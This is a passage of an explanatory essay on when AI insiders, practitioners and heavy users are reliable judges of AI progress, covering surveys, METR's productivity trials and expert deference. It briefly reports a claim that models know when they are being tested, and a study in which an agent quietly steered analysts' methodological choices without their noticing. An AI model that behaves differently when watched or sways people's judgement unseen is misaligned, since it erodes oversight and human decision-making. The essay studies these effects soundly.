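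Real selection is weaker than this, because people also join labs for the pay or the colleagues. If the correlation between someone's guess and their keenness to join is 0.3, and the keenest 16% join, the average error is 0.3 × 1.53, or about 0.46 standard deviations, which is less than 5 points. That error would halve if staff then saw internal results that pointed to 60 and gave them as much weight as their original guess.

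The example also assumes that people in general are right on average, but outsiders' forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low. If the bell curve were centred on 45 instead, the people more than one standard deviation above the centre would guess about 60 on average, which is correct. Selection makes insiders more optimistic than everyone else, but either group could be closer to the truth.

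### Who stays, and how colleagues change their minds

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has worked there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. If the estimate is right, about half of the staff in November 2026 had joined since February, so the staff's views probably depended more on whom Anthropic had recently hired than on who had left.

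People can also leave for opposite reasons. Someone who finds progress disappointing may quietly take another job. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he expected AI to become extremely powerful. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Resignations like his lower the average forecast among the staff who remain, while quiet departures by sceptics raise it. Outsiders don't have the figures to tell which effect is larger.

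Staff who stay hear many of the same arguments. According to a Washington Post investigation, Dario Amodei addresses Anthropic's staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The newspaper spoke to more than a dozen people who knew the company's culture and concluded that staff treat certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans.

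Adopting a colleague's view can be sensible, because the colleague may have watched a training run or used a model that you haven't. But if you adopt the views of several colleagues, you may count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a new employee hears ten colleagues predict human-level AI by 2028, and each prediction alone would justify doubling the odds. The employee should multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, if the colleagues formed their views independently, but only by 2 if they all got the idea from the same memo.

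### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers. Both groups estimated when AI could match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They largely agreed about what AI could do at the time, but staff expected it to do much more by 2030 than the other adults did.

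| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% said yes | 39% said yes |
| Does a task that suits AI take a quarter of the time or less with it? | 59% said yes | 26% of those who use AI at work said yes |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | Over half said yes | 5% of workers said yes |
| What share of your working hours could AI cover by 2030? | 75% on average | 28% on average, among workers |

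The researchers also fed people's answers about things like time saved and how quickly companies adopt AI into an economic model that Anthropic had built. The median employee's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. No one gave these growth figures directly. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap. Growth of 17.1% a year would double the economy in about four and a half years, which has never happened, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026).

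*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on the Korean programming forum PyTorchKR, describes important differences between the two surveys. Anthropic polled its own staff, from every department, and didn't weight their answers. The polling firm Morning Consult recruited the public from an opt-in online panel, then weighted the answers to match the US adult population. Its sample excluded adults who don't use the internet, and Sacher and colleagues accept that weighting may not correct every difference.

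Only members of the public had the option to answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them as people who didn't expect a Nobel-level discovery would have lowered the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%, which would have widened the gap.

Many employees didn't take part either. Anthropic had more than 5,000 staff by late November, and if it was already close to that size in August, only about a quarter answered. People with strong views about AI's future may have been keener to answer.

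### Better evidence, selection or money?

Staff may expect more because they have better evidence, and Sacher and colleagues lean towards this explanation. People who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was almost the same among staff and the public. The researchers therefore think the two groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, and doubt that they have different theories of how the job market works.

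The experience of Anthropic's staff is unusual. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. This makes it less likely that the tools only looked useful because the most productive people adopted them first. But the models were improving over the same period, and more output isn't always more valuable. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

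The gap in time savings is the easiest to explain by better evidence, because people were reporting what had already happened to them. Part of that gap may still come from their jobs, since Anthropic employs many programmers and AI is better suited to programming than to nursing or cooking. A comparison with programmers at other companies who had the same tools would be fairer. Better evidence is a weaker explanation for the gap on Nobel-level discoveries, because the groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Staff would need to know something about unreleased models or the pace of research for evidence to explain that gap.

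The public's views have moved a little towards the staff's. Morning Consult repeated its survey with 7,613 adults from September 17 to 24, and the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the rise. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes solution on September 8, so some people may have been responding to new evidence. But Coxon announced his resignation the same day, in a post that drew more than 115 million views, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two events.

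There is also older evidence for selection. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports a median answer of 2040 among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and 2050 among highly cited AI researchers. The groups were small, with 72 and 29 answers. Hardly anyone at those conferences had access to secret frontier models or shares in a company that built them, so the most likely reason for the gap is that people who thought general AI was achievable were more inclined to work on it, although they may also have thought harder about the question.

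Financial self-interest is the most difficult explanation to test. An employee couldn't raise Anthropic's share price by answering an internal poll, so few had a reason to lie. Staff who wanted to advertise the company's products could also have exaggerated what AI can do now, but on that question they mostly agreed with the public. Still, someone with most of their savings in one company may sincerely come to believe the forecasts that would make them rich. Anthropic also chose what to publish, and it released the results on October 16, about a month before its shares began trading.

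Private statements can help show whether insiders believe what they say in public. Court records contain an internal memo from 2022 in which Amodei gave a 20% to 30% chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity. Anthropic had not yet released a model to the public, so Amodei didn't invent this view to promote one. The memo makes it much harder to dismiss the company's public warnings as marketing, though a leader might also stress the stakes to inspire staff.

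Better data could separate the explanations, because they lead to different expectations:

| Data | If staff have better evidence | If labs attract optimists | If money shapes their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts people made before joining | Similar to those of comparable people who didn't join | Already higher | Similar to those of comparable people who didn't join |
| Length of service | Forecasts rise after people gain access to internal models | Forecasts change little | Forecasts rise as people's shares become more valuable |
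| Views of people who left | Stay high at first, then depend on public evidence | Stay high | Fall after people sell their shares |
| Anonymous answers | Same as named answers | Same as named answers | Lower than named answers, if staff exaggerate on purpose |

If insiders' forecasts rise with length of service, the cause could be colleagues' influence or the evidence they see at work. Researchers could test this by comparing people in the same office who do and don't have access to unreleased models. If only those with access raised their forecasts, evidence would be the better explanation.

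Anthropic could already do some of this work by comparing the survey answers of recent recruits with those of long-serving staff. In its *Claude at Work Survey*, which covered how staff use AI, the company asked for each person's name, team, years of software engineering experience and start date. But answers given under a name can't show what people would say anonymously.

A study could also compare the forecasts of staff who stand to gain different amounts from a rising share price. Kedrosky argues that newer employees may have received their stock at much higher prices than early employees did, but gives no figures. Even with figures, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because many early employees came from the AI safety community and may have had different forecasts before they owned any shares.

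### Shares and silence

Lab staff can have a great deal to lose by speaking. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and later fell closer to $1 trillion. Employees who own shares have reason to avoid saying anything that would lower the share price, and contracts can discourage them further.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back earned shares, and it released most former staff from their promises.

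Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid someone to criticise a company. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in 2024 that the company had never tied them to earned shares. But it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said Anthropic was removing these terms because they conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed one could now say so, but Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

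These agreements make silence harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without an agreement half of unhappy former employees would criticise a company in public, and contented ones never would. Silence is then twice as likely from a contented person as from an unhappy one, so it is modest evidence that things are going well. If an agreement reduces the share of unhappy people who speak to 5%, silence is only about 1.05 times as likely from a contented person, and a listener can learn almost nothing from it. A listener who doesn't know about the agreement will still find the silence reassuring.

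In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet covered by any law.

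The signatories asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. Two years later, former Anthropic employees asked The Washington Post for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

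Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its stock. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but warning that its industry might kill everyone was unlikely to raise their value.

Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence of accuracy, because it doesn't correct the effects of selection or of colleagues' opinions. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to speak freely, but *AI 2027* still overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. Coxon's first-hand observations deserve more weight than his forecast. He told Axios that models knowing when they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This claim is about what models already do, and other people with access could check it.

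People who stay at a lab sometimes speak just as bluntly. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Admitting the lack of a plan has no obvious commercial benefit, but the extinction warning might have one, because it implies that Anthropic's technology is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic's share prospectus also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

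### When insiders have reason to understate

A company that is selling a model, raising money or recruiting benefits if people think its technology is very capable. The incentive can reverse when the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold may need stronger safeguards, which cost money and can delay its release.

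A team could keep a model below a threshold without falsifying any results. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, so the team could test with a small computing budget or stop once it had a reassuring answer. The staff who judge the results may also want to ship the model. When Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, for instance, it relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

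A motive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, and companies do sometimes report unwelcome results, as OpenAI did when it raised its risk ratings in 2025. Unwelcome reports deserve more weight than reassuring ones. For example, if staff say that a model is over a threshold 40% of the time when it is and 5% of the time when it isn't, that report is 8 times as likely when it's true as when it's false. They would then say that the model is under the threshold 95% of the time when that's true and 60% of the time when it's false, so the reassuring report is only about 1.6 times as likely when it's true.

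Individual employees can have their own reasons to understate what AI can do. Between early 2025 and autumn 2026, entry-level jobs fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hiring, Zhou reports, and about a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. A junior programmer whose employer asks how much of their job AI could do might prefer to give a low number, especially on a signed form, but give a much higher number to a friend who is thinking of investing.

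### Outsiders are selected too

Lab staff can fairly reply that selection also affects the people who disagree with them. In the example where the true score is 60, the 84% of people who didn't join a lab would guess about 57 on average, slightly too low, because the labs had taken the most optimistic people. A university department that lost its most optimistic researchers to industry could also guess too low for the same reason.

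The outsiders the public hears from may be much further off. If only people who guessed below 50 became professional critics of AI, their average guess would be about 45. A television program with one typical insider and one typical critic would broadcast guesses of 75 and 45. Viewers wouldn't hear from anyone between 50 and 70, although about two-thirds of people are in that range. The midpoint of the two guesses would be correct here, but only because the example makes both groups equally extreme.

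Critics have interests too. A writer who has built an audience on scepticism may lose subscribers by admitting that a new model is impressive, and a professor who can't afford large experiments has reason to hope they aren't necessary. Organisations that warn about AI need donors or clients who take the danger seriously. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, which would have less to do if everyone trusted the companies' own standards. Having such an interest doesn't make him wrong, and the same is true of Anthropic employees who own shares in the company.

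Many academics also spend their days among people who think about AI constantly. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, found through AI conferences, and more than 5,000 US adults. Nearly 80% of the experts thought that people in the US interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of adults said they did. Part of this gap may come from adults underreporting their use. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that people don't always know when they are using AI.

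## What do practitioners learn from using models in their own work?

Practitioners see what happens when someone relies on a model's work. A programmer finds out whether a fix causes problems months later, and a doctor finds out what a missed diagnosis did to the patient. This makes them good judges of a model's output in their own field. They are much worse at judging how much time AI saves them. In the best-known test, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down.

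### What counts as a correct result

Software benchmarks usually mark code by running tests on it. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to its finding that maintainers would reject many of the AI-written changes that pass the SWE-bench test. A lab that sees only the scores will overestimate how much of this work a model can finish.

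Scientists also need more than a plausible final answer. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* draws on interviews with 17 scientists. A researcher who gives an AI system a literature review to do has to check whether it missed conflicting evidence or cited papers that don't support its claims. After a data analysis, they need to know which methods the system used, which files it opened and whether they can reproduce the results.

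Practitioners also know how long a mistake takes to fix. Without knowing this, nobody can tell from a benchmark score of 99% whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Suppose a document takes 10 minutes to write by hand, or 4 minutes to check if a model drafts it, so the model saves 6 minutes. If one extra error in every 100 documents gets past the check and takes 10 hours to fix, corrections add an average of 6 minutes per document, which cancels the saving.

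Some parts of a job hardly appear in benchmarks. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users of its Claude models in 2026, many of them, especially the more experienced, named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of sessions were management tasks. Some of these managers may never have asked Claude to help them manage, so their answers are better evidence of what the job requires than of how well Claude would do it.

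Expertise also affects how well people use a model. Anthropic found in its usage data that people who knew the subject of a task succeeded more often with its programming tool and recovered more easily from errors, while coding skill mattered less. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but finished less. A novice could come away more impressed with the agent than an expert who had noticed its mistakes.

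### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who then worked at Google and the University of Toronto, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed, and hospitals still want radiologists. US training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016 while adopting hundreds of AI models. Hinton told the newspaper that the forecast had been too broad and was meant to cover only reading images. Hinton still thought it was right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

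A radiologist could have pointed out in 2016 that reading images is only part of the job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss findings with other doctors and carry out procedures. If AI makes scans quicker to read, doctors may order more of them, and someone still has to take responsibility for each report.

But the number of radiologists is weak evidence about how well AI reads scans. A hospital might keep its radiologists even if a model read every image better than they did, because of the law, insurance or the other work they do. Radiologists also have an interest in believing that AI can't replace them. Their testimony is most useful when they describe particular scans that a model got wrong and explain why.

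Even a useful tool can make an expert less accurate. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used it. This group was small, and the software was much simpler than today's models, but a hospital would not have found the problem by testing the software and the readers separately.

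### A maintainer changes his mind about AI bug reports

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, the code library in which Claude Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. In 2024 and 2025, he complained repeatedly about AI-written reports that described nonexistent security flaws in convincing detail. Volunteers had to investigate each report before they could reject it.

In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl project a long list of possible problems found with AI tools. Its developers made about 50 fixes as a result, and Stenberg praised the tools publicly. Bad reports kept arriving, and in January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. By that spring, Stenberg was complaining mainly about the volume of reports, because many of the AI-assisted ones had become very good and took hours a day to handle.

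Stenberg was a reliable witness throughout because he saw the false alarms as well as the successes, whereas a company can choose which of its model's discoveries to publish. His praise was also more credible because he had complained for so long.

Stenberg was judging the reports, though, and their quality depended on the people who sent them as well as on the models. Someone who pastes code into a chatbot and forwards the answer will produce worse reports than a researcher who checks each finding. In mid-2025, Stenberg could accurately say that most AI reports reaching curl were worthless, but anyone who concluded that AI couldn't find real flaws in curl would have been wrong within months.

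### METR's 2025 trial

Programmers can judge a piece of code by reading it, but to judge how much time AI saved them, they need to know how long the same task would have taken without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested whether programmers could estimate the time saved. The study recruited 16 developers who had worked for about five years on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

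Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. Because the developers had described the tasks beforehand, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

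The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The tasks took two hours on average. Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as:

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time without AI) − 1

A negative value means AI saved time. The table's last column applies each result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in time | Time with AI |
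|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The 19% slowdown has a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so its size is uncertain. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. The 19% estimate is lower because it corrects for those tasks being, by chance, slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts.

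The machine-learning experts included frontier-lab staff and academics. They knew how the study worked and which projects took part, and METR offered them money for accurate forecasts. Their forecasts were still less accurate than those of the developers, who knew their own projects.

The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they misjudged how AI changed those times. Someone who spends 119 minutes on a task and thinks AI saved 20% must believe it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, when on average it would have taken 100. They did each task only once, so they couldn't correct this belief by comparing their times with and without AI on the same task.

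Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said using AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear.

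The team examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. In a separate test, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix on their own, but usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

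These explanations limit how far the result applies. A programmer who starts a small project or works on unfamiliar code has less knowledge of their own that would go unused if AI did the work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a realistic task and found that AI tools cut the time they spent by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The researchers chose the task, so the engineers did not have years of experience with that problem.

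### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

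METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because AI had become so popular. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

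A hypothetical example shows how this biases the result. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time by 50% on half of them and by 5% on the rest, so the true average saving is 27.5%. If the developers hold back 30 of the 50 tasks on which AI helps most, the study measures 20 tasks with a large saving and 50 with a small one, and reports an average of about 18%. Randomising the remaining tasks doesn't correct this, because the missing ones are never assigned to either group.

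Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken. METR thinks the true time saved was probably greater than its raw figures.

Giving up $50 an hour to keep using AI is good evidence that these developers valued it, but not that it made them faster. Developers in the first trial also kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed them down. People may prefer a tool because it makes their work less tiring.

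### How large is the effect now?

METR says recent models bring "material acceleration", but calls its second trial only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, and between 5% and 25% depending on the tasks and developers.

Self-reports are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. According to the investor site Angels Den, the workers reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer a long survey about AI.

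AI can speed up a task by more than it increases the value of someone's work, because it changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends one hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. Without AI, the researcher would never have built the chart, because it was worth only two hours of work. AI made the task ten times faster but only doubled the researcher's productivity in that hour.

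The same problem affects estimates from work records. METR (2026) analysed Claude Code records from seven of its technical staff, and estimated that the tasks they used it for would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates, because engineers without AI would build less or something different.

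Doing tasks faster doesn't always lead to more finished work either. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes data from the software company CircleCI on 28 million runs of the automatic checks programmers use when they change code. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of its software fell by 7%. Teams may have been writing more code than they could review and repair.

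Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found a similar pattern in research. In the study, 400 randomly chosen social scientists got free access to Claude Code for two months. After six months, they had started 14% more projects that used data than a control group had, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, and many people in the control group used AI anyway. For data analysis, 42% of those given access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group.

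The study also followed researchers who chose to adopt such tools, and they produced more research than those who didn't. A university that looked only at its early adopters could easily credit AI with the whole difference, although these researchers may have been more productive to begin with.

AI was probably saving experienced developers time by early 2026. The average saving was probably larger than METR's raw estimates of 4% and 18%, but well short of the threefold speedup people reported. Nearly all of this evidence predates the much stronger models released later in 2026, so the saving is probably larger today, though these studies can't show by how much.

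### Analysts who followed the agent

Practitioners can also misjudge how much of their reasoning is their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts experienced in causal inference (using data to work out what caused what) to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with help from Claude Code. The analysts had to estimate whether the programme raised productivity and then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it.

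Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices that the analysts faced along the way. They had to decide:

- whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar of operating costs
- whether to compare farms' results directly, with adjustments, or to compare how the results changed over time
- whether the estimate should cover all of the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme
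- whether every farm should count equally or larger producers should count more

A competent analyst could defend either option in each choice. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour each time, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify any data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, so about 86% chose a given option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when it favoured the alternative. The coin flip that decided which option the agent favoured therefore moved their choices by 72 percentage points. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them.

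Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but they seldom said where their reasons had come from. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can therefore influence an analyst's conclusion by influencing how the analyst measures success, without arguing for the conclusion itself.

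Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the result as a test of the common assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter. But the experiment made deference fairly likely. The analysts were new to farming, the data was artificial, and almost a third of the analysts had worked professionally in analysis for two years or less. The agent was also told to take sides, and it usually gave its opinion before the analyst had one. An analyst with no strong view could reasonably accept either option.

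KIberblick reports that even an ordinary agent, without these instructions, chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten analysts use the same model and recommend the same method, their agreement may be little better evidence than one analyst's opinion, even if they never consulted each other.

The agent still seems to have improved the quality of the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst could therefore correctly say that the agent helped while being mistaken about who chose the method.

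People also misjudge what influences their decisions when AI isn't involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed houses with manipulated asking prices to estate agents and students. The prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted it, but the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, mostly insisted that they had relied on their professional judgement.

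### When a practitioner's word is enough

Practitioners deserve the most trust when they describe a particular output they have checked. Thomas Bloom could correct OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems almost immediately because he knew what counted as a solution and which papers contained one. Practitioners' reports of recurring failures deserve similar trust. If several lawyers independently report that a model invents a certain kind of citation, a policymaker can act on that without waiting for a controlled trial, especially if the lawyers can show examples.

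Practitioners' assessments of a model are less reliable when no answer is clearly right. An analyst who says a model has good judgement may have adopted the model's judgement during the work. Employers could reduce this problem by asking people to write down their own view before they consult the model, or by having the model present the best case for each option.

Expertise also doesn't transfer well between fields. O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for work outside their expertise. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but when they carried out the work, people whose skills were far from the subject did 13% worse than experts in it. So a surgeon can't judge AI-written contracts much better than any other careful reader can.

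Practitioners don't learn much about a model they haven't tried by using another one. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, views of what AI could already do varied with experience and occupation, but expectations about the pace of progress were strikingly uniform. Daily work seems to have taught these users about current models but given them no special knowledge of future ones. Practitioners should say which model they used and when, because an accurate complaint can go out of date within months.

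Claims about time saved need measurement, whether they come from a bank's programmers or from the 132 engineers and researchers whom Anthropic (2025) surveyed about their own work. One person can copy METR's method by listing tasks in advance, flipping a coin to decide whether to allow AI for each, and recording the time, but will learn little from their own tasks alone. METR's first trial used 246 tasks and measured the effect to within about 18 percentage points either way. With 25 tasks, the margin would be about 58 points, too wide to distinguish a large saving from a slowdown. An employer could get a useful answer by combining the records of many staff, if they don't leave out the tasks they least want to do without AI.

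## What do heavy users notice, and where does heavy use mislead?

Heavy users learn how a model normally behaves, and they have several times noticed faults that the developer's tests missed. They are less reliable at explaining those faults. They also go wrong when they assume that a model that does their work well will do other people's work equally well.

### Telling AI writing from human writing

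*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides good evidence that heavy use can build skill. The researchers paid nine people to read short English nonfiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Every AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one and was about as long, so readers couldn't judge by the topic.

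Four of the readers didn't use AI for writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, so they did little better than guessing. Even so, they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five often used AI to write or edit. On the same 60 articles, they identified 93% of the AI ones and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones.

These five went on to read 240 more articles without being told which ones they had got wrong. Their majority vote misjudged only 1 of all 300 articles, while the average member alone misjudged about 9%. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 99% of the time. A single teacher or editor probably wouldn't do as well as the panel.

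The occasional users looked for the wrong signs, such as unusual words or a neutral tone. The frequent users knew which words models overuse, including "testament" and "crucial", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does.

This knowledge can go out of date suddenly. One of the five readers caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers then switched to o1-pro, a reasoning model, which was a kind none of the readers had used. This reader, who took informal writing as a sign of a human author, caught 17% of o1-pro's articles, and none once the researchers prompted it to write more like a person. Another reader did worst on articles by Claude, which they had never used.

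The group was also small, and the researchers recruited four of its members because they resembled the first reader who did well. The study shows that some frequent users have this skill, but not how many.

### Do experienced users get better results?

Anthropic (2026) compared Claude users during one week in February. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points between people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 after Anthropic also allowed for differences in model, country and type of use.

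Practice may explain why long-time users succeed more often, but so may selection. If a third of last year's new users gave up because Claude kept failing them, those who remained would have a higher success rate than this year's newcomers even if nobody had learned anything. Anthropic also had Claude judge which conversations succeeded, and someone who signed up long ago isn't necessarily a heavy user.

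Claude Code's users are a better match, since they spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Across about 400,000 of their sessions, people whom Claude rated as novices at the task achieved a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time. People with at least an intermediate understanding did so 28% to 33% of the time. The study didn't compare people by hours of use, so it can't show how much practice with the tool makes up for not knowing the subject.

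The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users therefore learn more than cautious users about what the model can do unsupervised, but they may also see fewer of its mistakes because they aren't watching each step.

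In its survey of Claude users, Anthropic found that people who handed over more whole tasks also thought AI could do a larger share of their work. Handing over tasks may have taught them what AI can do, or they may have handed them over because they already thought highly of AI. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

### Complaints that turned out to be right

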